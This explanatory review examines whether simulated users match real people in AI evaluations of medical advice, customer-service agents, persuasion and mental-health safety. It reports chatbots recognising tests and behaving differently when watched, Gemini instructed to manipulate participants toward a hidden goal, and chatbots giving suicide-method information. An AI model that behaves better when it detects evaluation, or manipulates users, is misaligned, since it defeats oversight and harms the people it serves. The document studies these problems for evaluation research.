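The first problem was that people left out relevant information. The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

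The second problem was that people often didn't use a correct suggestion. Relevant conditions appeared in about twice as many conversations as final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

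The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One reply advised lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly advised emergency care. Tests with a simulated patient who phrases the case the same way every time are likely to miss such inconsistencies.

These participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more fully or less clearly. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests once models succeed in the written ones.

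### Have newer systems closed the gap?

The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between real and simulated patients with newer models, but some later studies are relevant to parts of it.

The largest study suggests that a chatbot can partly make up for what people leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a Google system in the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the system. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before offering a diagnosis. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate, judged by whether the right diagnosis was among the system's top five.

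Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded, but this result covers only the system's conclusions. Better interviewing therefore addresses the first problem in the Oxford conversations, but the result doesn't show whether users would accept the correct diagnosis.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each, and it recommended too little care in 52% of the emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people are meant to ask follow-up questions instead of relying on one response. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that real users would fare better, because the Oxford study shows that conversation can also make the results worse.

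A more direct comparison may come from *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025. According to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, the trial compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine and with DeepSeek alone.

### Customer service in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for AI agents, which take actions as well as talk. It uses the retail tasks in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to do things such as return an order. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in exactly the right state and gives the customer all the information the task requires.

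The first experiment changed only the model playing the customer and kept GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate over 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This nine-point gap could easily be larger than the difference between two releases of an agent, so scores from tests with different simulators aren't comparable.

They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The calibration error is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across those levels:

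$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. For American participants, the error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with these participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

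Some of this error is probably due to chance. The researchers defined the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The agent might therefore also have done better on the "0%" tasks in a second set of runs with simulated customers.

Dialect made a large difference. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were that old. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

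Because of how the tasks were selected, the simulated success rate averages 50%, almost exactly the rate for real speakers of Standard American English. But the calibration error for this group was still 11.7 points, because overestimates on some tasks and underestimates on others cancel out only in the average. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the error was 20.3 points, and the simulated average was more than 10 points too high.

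Simulated conversations were also misleading about why tasks failed. The researchers examined 45 failures with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones, where the user was the more common cause. A company that relied on the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes and neglect how it handles confused or incomplete requests.

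### What simulated users get wrong

The same differences appear in ordinary chatbot use. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, such as nutrition and job applications, with simulated conversations about the same tasks. The simulated users typically wrote far more and revealed more about themselves, and they praised the chatbot more often. Giving the simulator a detailed persona made it reveal even more, and GPT-5.2 with such a persona wrote 14 times as many words as real users.

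*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users in customer service likewise gave all the relevant information at the start and cooperated when the agent made errors. They also never showed real frustration. In the same paper, agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with some simulated users.

Simulated users can also dispute a chatbot's mistakes more often than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which the chatbot had endorsed or challenged the user's stated position, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. After an endorsement, one GPT-based simulator disputed the chatbot's position 16% of the time when the position was correct and 58% of the time when it was wrong. Real users did so 7% and 12% of the time. In a test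 of whether a chatbot reinforces false beliefs, such a simulator would often correct an error that a real person would accept. Huang counted only users who replied, so some who disagreed may have left without being counted, but the simulator is still a poor guide to what people type when they do reply.

| Measure | Real users | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per conversation | 150 | 309 to 2,102 | *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (six prompted simulators) |
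| Messages with polite phrases | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Messages with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Disputes after a wrong endorsement | 12% | 58% | Huang (one simulator) |

Spelling and grammar have become less reliable for telling simulated users from real ones. GPT-4o-mini made errors at no more than a third of the rate of real users, but GPT-5.2, given only the persona "a human user", made them slightly more often than real users did.

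Variety has been harder to reproduce, as it was in simulated surveys. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models against 30 results from studies of people's security and privacy attitudes and behavior. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents. With personas written for the topic, 754 of 759 simulated participants chose the highest answer. With more general personas, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not having a shredder.

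The models' average scores were between 50 and 64 out of 100, and they did worst on behaviour. These tests ask whether a simulation reproduces an experimental effect, such as people disclosing more on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey. If $r$ is the rate of the behaviour in one condition divided by the rate in the other, the score for an effect in the right direction is

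$$50+50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}$$

with $r$ capped at 100. A score of 50 therefore means that the simulation shows no effect at all. The median was 51.5, equivalent to a behaviour being only about 15% more common in one condition than in the other.

High scores on these tests aren't necessarily good either, because the formula ignores the size of the effect in people. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 for some behaviour tests. To score that high, the behaviour must be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other. A difference that large is more likely to grossly exaggerate the effect in people than to simulate it accurately.

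Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average, about ten points below the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and letting GPT-5 reason for longer slightly lowered its score. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be worse at imitating decisions that people make by rules of thumb. The models they tested are from 2025, and today's could behave differently, but the results suggest that a better assistant won't necessarily make a better simulated user.

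### Simulators trained on real users

AI assistants play clear, helpful and polite users, perhaps because they are trained to have those traits themselves. In a test from *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 saw real conversations without the user's last message and tried to reconstruct it. An LLM judge then scored how much each message resembled a user's writing. The 998 real messages averaged 4.07, and GPT-5's versions averaged 2.94. The largest gap was in the pacing of information.

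One way to make simulated users more realistic is to train a model on what real users write. UserLM was trained on WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that UserLM's mix of praise, complaints and other feedback differed from that of real users by 6.7 points, compared with 25 to 45 points for the prompted simulators. UserLM also came much closer to real users in how much personal information it revealed.

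UserLM had an advantage in this test because some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. It erred in the opposite direction from the prompted simulators, writing only 90 words per conversation and using a much narrower vocabulary than real users. This was partly because the researchers followed its developers' advice to limit each message to 25 words. When it simulated job applicants, it didn't mention former clients or co-workers, although real applicants did. In the customer-service comparison, it sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

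Trained simulators are also harder to adapt to a new kind of user or assistant, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). This is a serious drawback for harm evaluations, because an evaluator may need to simulate a frightened 15-year-old, and ordinary chat logs may contain few examples to train on.

Other researchers are trying to add what prompted simulators lack. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* has the simulator write the user's next message and also rate each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. *KnowSim* (2026) tracks what the simulated user knows and updates it during the conversation, so an explanation can change what the user understands.

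Developers also train assistants on simulated conversations, so these choices affect more than test scores. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared assistants trained with different simulators and said which they preferred. This is a good way to judge a simulator meant for training, although people may prefer an assistant that isn't safer for them.

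### The right level and the right ranking

Most of this evidence concerns absolute scores, such as an agent's success rate. A simulator that added 14 points to every agent's success rate would still rank the agents correctly.

Neither of the main comparisons is a good test of whether simulated users produce the same ranking of AI systems as real users. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent. Bean and colleagues used three models, but people did about equally well with all of them, so there was little difference to rank.

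The extra points may not be the same for every system. In Breda and colleagues' trial, versions that interviewed people were more accurate than the version that let them guide the conversation. If a simulated patient listed every symptom in the first message, the weaker version would look nearly as accurate as the others, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that asking questions doesn't matter.

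The simulated user may also take on different traits depending on which system it talks to. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. The model may infer that the man is a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about exercise, or that he is less active if the coach speaks generally.

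Let $L$ be the written persona, $X$ the traits it leaves open, $A$ the system and $Y$ the outcome. The simulated average is

$$E[Y\mid A,L]=\sum_x E[Y\mid A,X=x,L]\;P(X=x\mid A,L)$$

In a randomised trial, the last term is the same for both systems because being assigned to a coach doesn't change whether someone is an athlete. In a simulation it can differ. Suppose athletes rate any coach 3 out of 5 and everyone else gives a 4. If the simulated man is an athlete in 70% of conversations with the technical coach and 30% of those with the other, the average ratings are 3.3 and 3.7, so the second coach appears better even though each kind of user rates the two coaches equally.

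Evaluators can look for drift in a simulated user by asking it, after the conversation, about something the system could not have changed, such as race. If the answers differ between systems, the systems were not tested on the same simulated people. Lin and colleagues found such differences with several families of models. Adding traits to the persona reduced the differences substantially when the traits were relevant to the system and the outcome, such as exercise habits. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

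### Does the system treat a simulated user as a real one?

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would give a wrong result if the system recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. Anthropic says models can often recognise tests. Current simulated users are far from perfectly realistic, and a model that can tell GPT-5's messages from those of real users could use the difference to recognise a test.

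Seshadri and colleagues' agent, GPT-4o, behaved differently with simulated customers than with people. It used polite phrases in 52.0% of its messages to simulated customers and 41.1% of its messages to people. It also omitted information or got it wrong in 31.4% of simulated tasks, compared with 12% to 24% across the human groups. GPT-4o may have been responding to the simulated customers being politer and asking more questions, so these differences don't show that it detected a test.

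Recognising tests can also distort comparisons between versions of a chatbot. Suppose two versions both give a harmful reply in 10% of conversations they take to be real and 2% of those they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new one 60%, their measured rates of harmful replies are 8.4% and 5.2%. The new version looks safer, but real users would receive harmful replies equally often from both.

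To check whether a simulated user's phrasing changes the system's replies, an evaluator could send the system a real user's opening message and a simulated version with the same facts, then compare the replies. This is harder to do for later turns because the real user's next message responds to what the original chatbot said.

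## Can simulated users measure persuasion and manipulation?

When a simulated customer asks an AI agent to return an order, an evaluator can check the shop's database to see whether the agent did it. A test of persuasion has no such record, because the outcome is a change in the user's beliefs or choices. If a simulated user's rating of a risky investment rises from 40 to 80 out of 100 after a chatbot argues for it, the model playing the user generated both ratings, and nothing else in the test can show whether a real person would have given them.

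An evaluation can instead measure just the chatbot's behavior, such as how often it tries to frighten users or make them feel guilty. Simulated users can help draw out such messages. But the counts are evidence of how people are affected only if chatbots that send more of these messages also change more people's beliefs or actions.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that link on Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example by rating their support for a policy, dividing money between a safe fund and a risky one, or saying which of two sleep supplements they preferred.

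The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups. With the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot.

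Participants then gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious because the researchers could not ethically cause real harm, but participants thought their own money was at stake.

An LLM judge searched Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, scapegoating and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

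| Share of participants who | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
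| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

"Changed sides" covers people who started out opposed to the side Gemini or the cards argued for. "Strengthened" covers the rest and means they moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale.

On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more people's views than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any measure, despite the large difference in cues. A modest difference is still possible, since the gap in the share of people who changed sides was about 3.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −3 to 10.

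Instructions to manipulate did have an effect in finance and health. In finance, the share of people who strengthened their view rose by about 7 percentage points. In health, that share rose by about 9 points, and the share who changed sides rose by about 14. Gemini with only the goal strengthened people's views on health less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics made it a duller conversation partner, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful on those topics. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive.

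### Is the number of manipulative cues a good surrogate?

The policy experiments give little support for treating the cue rate as a valid surrogate by Prentice's definition, which requires that a change in the cue rate always mean a change in how many people the chatbot persuades. Adding 21.5 points to the cue rate made no detectable difference to the outcome. Gemini with only the goal beat the cards by 14 points at getting people to change sides, even though more than nine in ten of its replies contained no cue. Most of its persuasive effect must have come from something else, such as ordinary arguments or the back-and-forth of a conversation. A developer who looked only at cue rates would have expected a much larger difference between the two versions.

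This is only one comparison between two sets of instructions. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the judge, so nobody knows whether cue rates would have predicted the larger differences in health and finance. To estimate trial-level surrogacy, they would need cue rates and human results for many versions of a chatbot.

People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more where it scapegoated a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. A total of these cues could therefore fall while the chatbot became more persuasive. The correlations do not show that appeals to guilt make people harder to persuade, because Gemini may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct these results for the number of correlations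 they examined.

The judge's labels are also noisy. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clear examples labelled by experts, but 57.3% on harder cases when measured against ordinary people's labels. On the harder cases, the experts agreed only weakly with the judge and not at all with ordinary people. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, but they would weaken any correlation between cues and outcomes.

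The cue rate was much higher with simulated users than with real people. In simulated policy conversations, 64.5% of replies contained a cue when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues think real and simulated participants behave differently enough to explain the higher rates. Another possible reason is that they could instruct Gemini to act more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. As with real people, the rate was higher when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and the ratio between the two rates was similar (2.9, compared with 3.4 with real people). Simulated users are therefore useful for finding out which instructions make a chatbot manipulative, even though the rates they produce are far too high.

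Some people regard manipulation as wrong whether or not it works, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. For them, the cue rate measures the wrong directly, so it needs no validation as a surrogate. But the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to, so a regulator applying that rule has to know how the techniques affect people.

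Results also depend on which country participants come from. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in five of 12. Because these comparisons pooled the conditions, they show that people in different countries change their minds and act at different rates, but not whether Gemini's effect differs by country. In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act on them. So even real people's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to their actions when an evaluator compares countries.

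### Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

Counting cues does not show how persuasive a chatbot is, so an evaluator might ask the simulated user whether it has changed its mind. Researchers have tested such answers by giving models the same arguments that real people read.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants gave their view on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and gave their view again. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details, personality scores and first answer to produce the second answer.

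Five of the six models showed no significant bias on average, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 points, but its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result. The comments also hardly changed the overall distribution of people's answers, so a simulation in which nobody changed their mind would probably have shown little bias too.

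The models did much worse when they had to predict participants' first answers from demographics and personality instead of being given them. All six got the starting views wrong, and then the final views as well. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found the same weakness when they simulated 341 participants from an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. Across 12 open models, the correlation between a person's real starting belief and the simulated one was never above 0.31.

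The users in harm evaluations are usually invented, so there are no real starting beliefs to give the simulator. Long conversations may make the problem worse, because after the first exchange the simulated user's current belief is also a prediction. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift, but they tested only a single step.

Simulated people also change their minds too readily. In Pohl and colleagues' study, people often kept their first answer but sometimes moved a long way, while the models changed more often and by smaller steps. A simulation with this pattern could miss the few people whose views a manipulative chatbot changes greatly. Proma and colleagues showed participants what others in their network believed and measured how strongly they moved towards the average of those beliefs. The correlation they used to measure this was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the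 12 models, reaching 0.55.

Pohl and colleagues' study also contains a small test of whether models reproduce a treatment effect. Participants were randomly assigned to see each topic worded either for or against. On basic income, the wording made little difference to how people responded to the comments. Their average support fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulation, it fell by 0.54 points when the statement favoured a basic income and by only 0.05 when it opposed one. An evaluator relying on the simulation would have reported an effect of wording that people did not show.

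Evaluators may also want to know which arguments persuade people, so they can tell developers what to change. Pohl and colleagues asked participants to rank the three comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were essentially unrelated to those of the people they simulated.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They made 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

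The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 60% of those that had succeeded. But the models agreed with each other more than with the posters, so averaging their judgments would not remove their shared errors. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. They also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more persuaded by replies that brought in new material.

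Some of the disagreement may come from how the forum works. A poster who never read a reply could not mark it as persuasive, and no model could predict that from the text. Still, the differences in which arguments worked are a serious problem for anyone using simulated users to look for manipulation, because a simulation that underrates emotional appeals would make an emotionally manipulative chatbot look safer than it is.

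### Following beliefs turn by turn

Most persuasion studies measure beliefs only before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that measures them after every message from the persuader. In the main version, GPT-5 argues against the participant's view for four turns, and the participant repeatedly rates a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100.

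In one set of 84 conversations about that statement, 44 people moved by about 4 points on average and the other 40 moved by about 44 points. The second group moved early and then drifted partway back. The method that found these groups always produces as many groups as researchers ask for, so there may be no sharp divide between them. But the overall average, about 23 points, describes neither group well, and a single measurement at the end would miss the drift back.

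The researchers then tested simulated targets, which are language models that play the person being persuaded. The simplest was a model with a prompt and a starting belief. As a check, they replaced GPT-5 with a naive persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the statement. The simple target moved 7.6 points more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, its support for letting governments censor the internet started at about 3% and stayed there after GPT-5 argued for it, but rose to 92% with the naive persuader.

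The simple target also responded unevenly to the two sides of an argument. When a persuader argued for a statement in one conversation and against it in a matching one, the distance the target moved differed by 15 points on average. A company testing its chatbot on such a target could easily mistake the target's own leanings for a political slant in the chatbot's persuasiveness.

The researchers' alternative represents the simulated person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements in which the probability of one depends on the others. A language model proposes four beliefs relevant to the main statement. A second model estimates how likely each combination of beliefs is, and software uses these estimates to set the strength of the links. Each simulated person also responds mainly to one kind of appeal: logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.

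After each message from the persuader, a language model splits the message into separate claims. It scores how strongly each claim supports the persuader's side ($p$, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to a given belief ($r$, from 0 to 1), and how much logic, emotion and credibility it contains. The simulation combines those last scores with the person's susceptibilities to give the claim's force, $\phi$. If the claim supports the persuader's side, the odds of the belief are then multiplied by

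$$1+\frac{\phi\,r}{3}\,(2p-1)$$

and a claim against the persuader's side lowers the odds in a similar way. The change spreads through the network to the main statement, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

Suppose a simulated person is 40% sure that short videos damage attention. They put the chance that social media make people stupid at 70% if short videos do damage attention and 30% if they don't, which gives 46% overall. A claim with $p=0.9$, $r=1$ and $\phi=1.5$ multiplies the odds of the belief about short videos by 1.4. This raises that belief from 40% to 48%, and belief in the main statement from 46% to 49%.

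| Target | Human-likeness score (0–100) | Replay error | Extra movement under repetition | Rank of repetition among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated target | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +7.6 points | 2nd |
| Simple target with the network described in its prompt | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +9.8 points | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −6.9 points | 6th |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | not tested | not tested |

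The human-likeness score, which rates how human the simulated target seems, is weaker evidence for the Bayesian network than it looks, because it comes from another automated proxy. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, assigned the score after reading each conversation along with the belief ratings. A simulation can match what a language model rates as human without matching how people change their minds, and here the simulation scored slightly higher than real people did.

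The replay test compares simulations directly with human outcomes. The researchers gave each simulated target the starting beliefs of a real participant and measured how far its later beliefs were from those of people who had started out similarly. The last row of the table gives the error when other people's results were used as the prediction. The Bayesian network had the smallest error, but it beat the simple target by only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 17-point gap on the judge's score thus corresponds to almost no difference in predicting what people came to believe. The test covered only one statement, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot result, not as a clear win for any of the simulations.

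The choice of target strongly affected which persuaders looked dangerous. The researchers tested the naive persuader, which repeats one sentence, and five leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on each kind of target. The naive persuader ranked first or second with the simple targets and last with the Bayesian network, while Gemini looked much less persuasive with the network than with the other targets. The simple targets are probably wrong, because repeating one sentence is unlikely to persuade people better than almost every leading model. The network's ranking may also be wrong, since its formula gives little weight to a message without logic, emotion or credibility, and the naive persuader's low rank largely follows from that. The researchers tested only GPT-5 on real people in these conversations, so they have no human ranking of the six persuaders to compare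 with the simulated ones.

The network's links also come from language models instead of human data, and one of its assumptions may be wrong. A third of its simulated people respond mainly to the speaker's credibility, but in a sample of 32 real conversations, participants changed their views less when GPT-5 appealed more to its own credibility. The sample is small and the result is only just statistically significant, though a larger set of earlier debates showed the same pattern.

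### A target that is too rational

Simple simulated targets are too easy to persuade. Others can be too hard, and either problem can put persuaders in the wrong order. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, could work out what someone knows and wants and use this to persuade them. The study compared people with a bot that follows fixed rules.

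In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know some of the proposals' effects. If the persuader reveals two particular facts, the target's best choice becomes the one the persuader wants, but revealing everything makes a different proposal best. In half of the games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other half the persuader has to ask. The bot playing the target answers such questions honestly, never volunteers anything, and switches only if another proposal is strictly better for it on the facts it has.

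| Persuader's success rate | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Bot, information hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot, information visible | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role, hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role, visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values, hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values, visible | 94% | 54% |

With real people as targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders when neither already knew what the target wanted. Its leads (51% against 34%, and 43% against 37%) could be due to chance. An evaluator who had only the bot would conclude, clearly wrongly, that o3 is a much worse persuader than a human in this situation.

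The researchers also worked out what the bot would have chosen after reading the conversations with people who played a role. When information was hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of these people, but the same messages would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Human persuaders' success rate would have fallen from 34% to 2% with the bot as the target. Because the messages were identical, these gaps come entirely from how the targets decided.

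People were easier to persuade than the bot, but their choices were never worse for them than the bot's, and in 19% of games they were better. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader at no apparent loss to themselves. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 succeeded with very few questions.

These results come from small and selected samples. The researchers dropped games in which the human target's first choice didn't fit that person's values, which removed 182 of the 413 role-playing games and 224 of the 422 games with real values. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. Excluding people whose first choice looked irrational should, if anything, have made the remaining targets more like the bot, but they still behaved very differently from it. The bot could be reprogrammed to volunteer information and to give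 way when two proposals are tied, but the researchers had to test people to learn that it needed those changes.

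## Can simulated users show harm to mental health and wellbeing?

Google DeepMind could test persuasion on real people because little was at stake beyond a small bonus payment. Researchers can't ethically give suicidal people a chatbot that might make them worse. They can observe ordinary users instead, but this is slow, and the most serious outcomes are too rare for most studies to detect, even though many people are exposed. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's report that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT.

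Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that a conversation doesn't really affect a clinician who is playing a patient, so it can't make them relapse or abandon treatment. They add that no study has shown that assessments with actors, a standard part of clinical training, can predict harm to real patients. They propose instead using simulated patients whose state of mind changes as they talk. But the same objection applies to these, because the conversation doesn't harm a language model either.

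### Building a vulnerable user

The mental-health company Spring Health developed *VERA-MH* to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk. For the May 2026 version's 100 personas, clinicians gave 30 a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. They then assigned other traits, such as social isolation, independently and at random. The personas are varied but don't form a realistic population, because isolation and suicide risk tend to go together in real people. A language model plays each persona for up to 30 turns and may end the conversation early if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer.

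SIM-VAIL is based on the idea that replies that would help most people can worsen a particular illness. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), for example, may feel better after reassurance but soon need it again. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users for up to ten turns, with instructions to stay in character and provoke a safety failure.

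Steenstra and colleagues simulated chatbot treatment for alcohol use disorder. Their 15 patients represent five types of drinker at three stages of readiness to change. When the chatbot sends a message, the model playing the patient interprets it in light of the patient's beliefs. It then updates ten ratings from 1 to 5, including hopelessness and craving, and explains the change. Finally, it chooses a way of coping and writes a reply. After each weekly session, a model writes a diary of the patient's week and decides whether the patient relapsed, dropped out, attempted suicide or suffered some other harm.

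*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents each patient as a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviours and events, linked by arrows, for example from anxiety to difficulty concentrating. The researchers derived the networks from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 patient profiles. One model draws a patient's network, and another speaks as the patient. The first model then tries to redraw the network from the conversation alone, and training favours conversations in which it succeeds. This teaches the simulated patient to talk consistently with its network, whether or not the network is accurate.

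### What the chatbots did

Bentley and colleagues tested an earlier version of VERA-MH, with ten personas, on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to the LLM judge, the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe in half of the conversations. In two, it gave information about suicide methods.

SIM-VAIL's judge scored nine chatbots in 810 conversations from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, though xAI's did not. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and judged the replies, the researchers tested Claude again with GPT-5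 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which is still low, but they didn't retest the other eight chatbots, so the ranking could still depend partly on which model plays the user.

SIM-VAIL also edited simulated conversations to test what changed the chatbot's replies. In about 500 conversations, it replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, then let the original and edited versions continue. The chatbot's next five replies were about 0.4 points less concerning in the edited version. In a separate experiment, it rewrote the user's message before the concerning reply to be calmer, and the chatbot's reply became much safer. Developers could use the first result to decide when to intervene. The second is a reason for caution about the scores, because real patients may phrase things differently from simulated users and get different replies.

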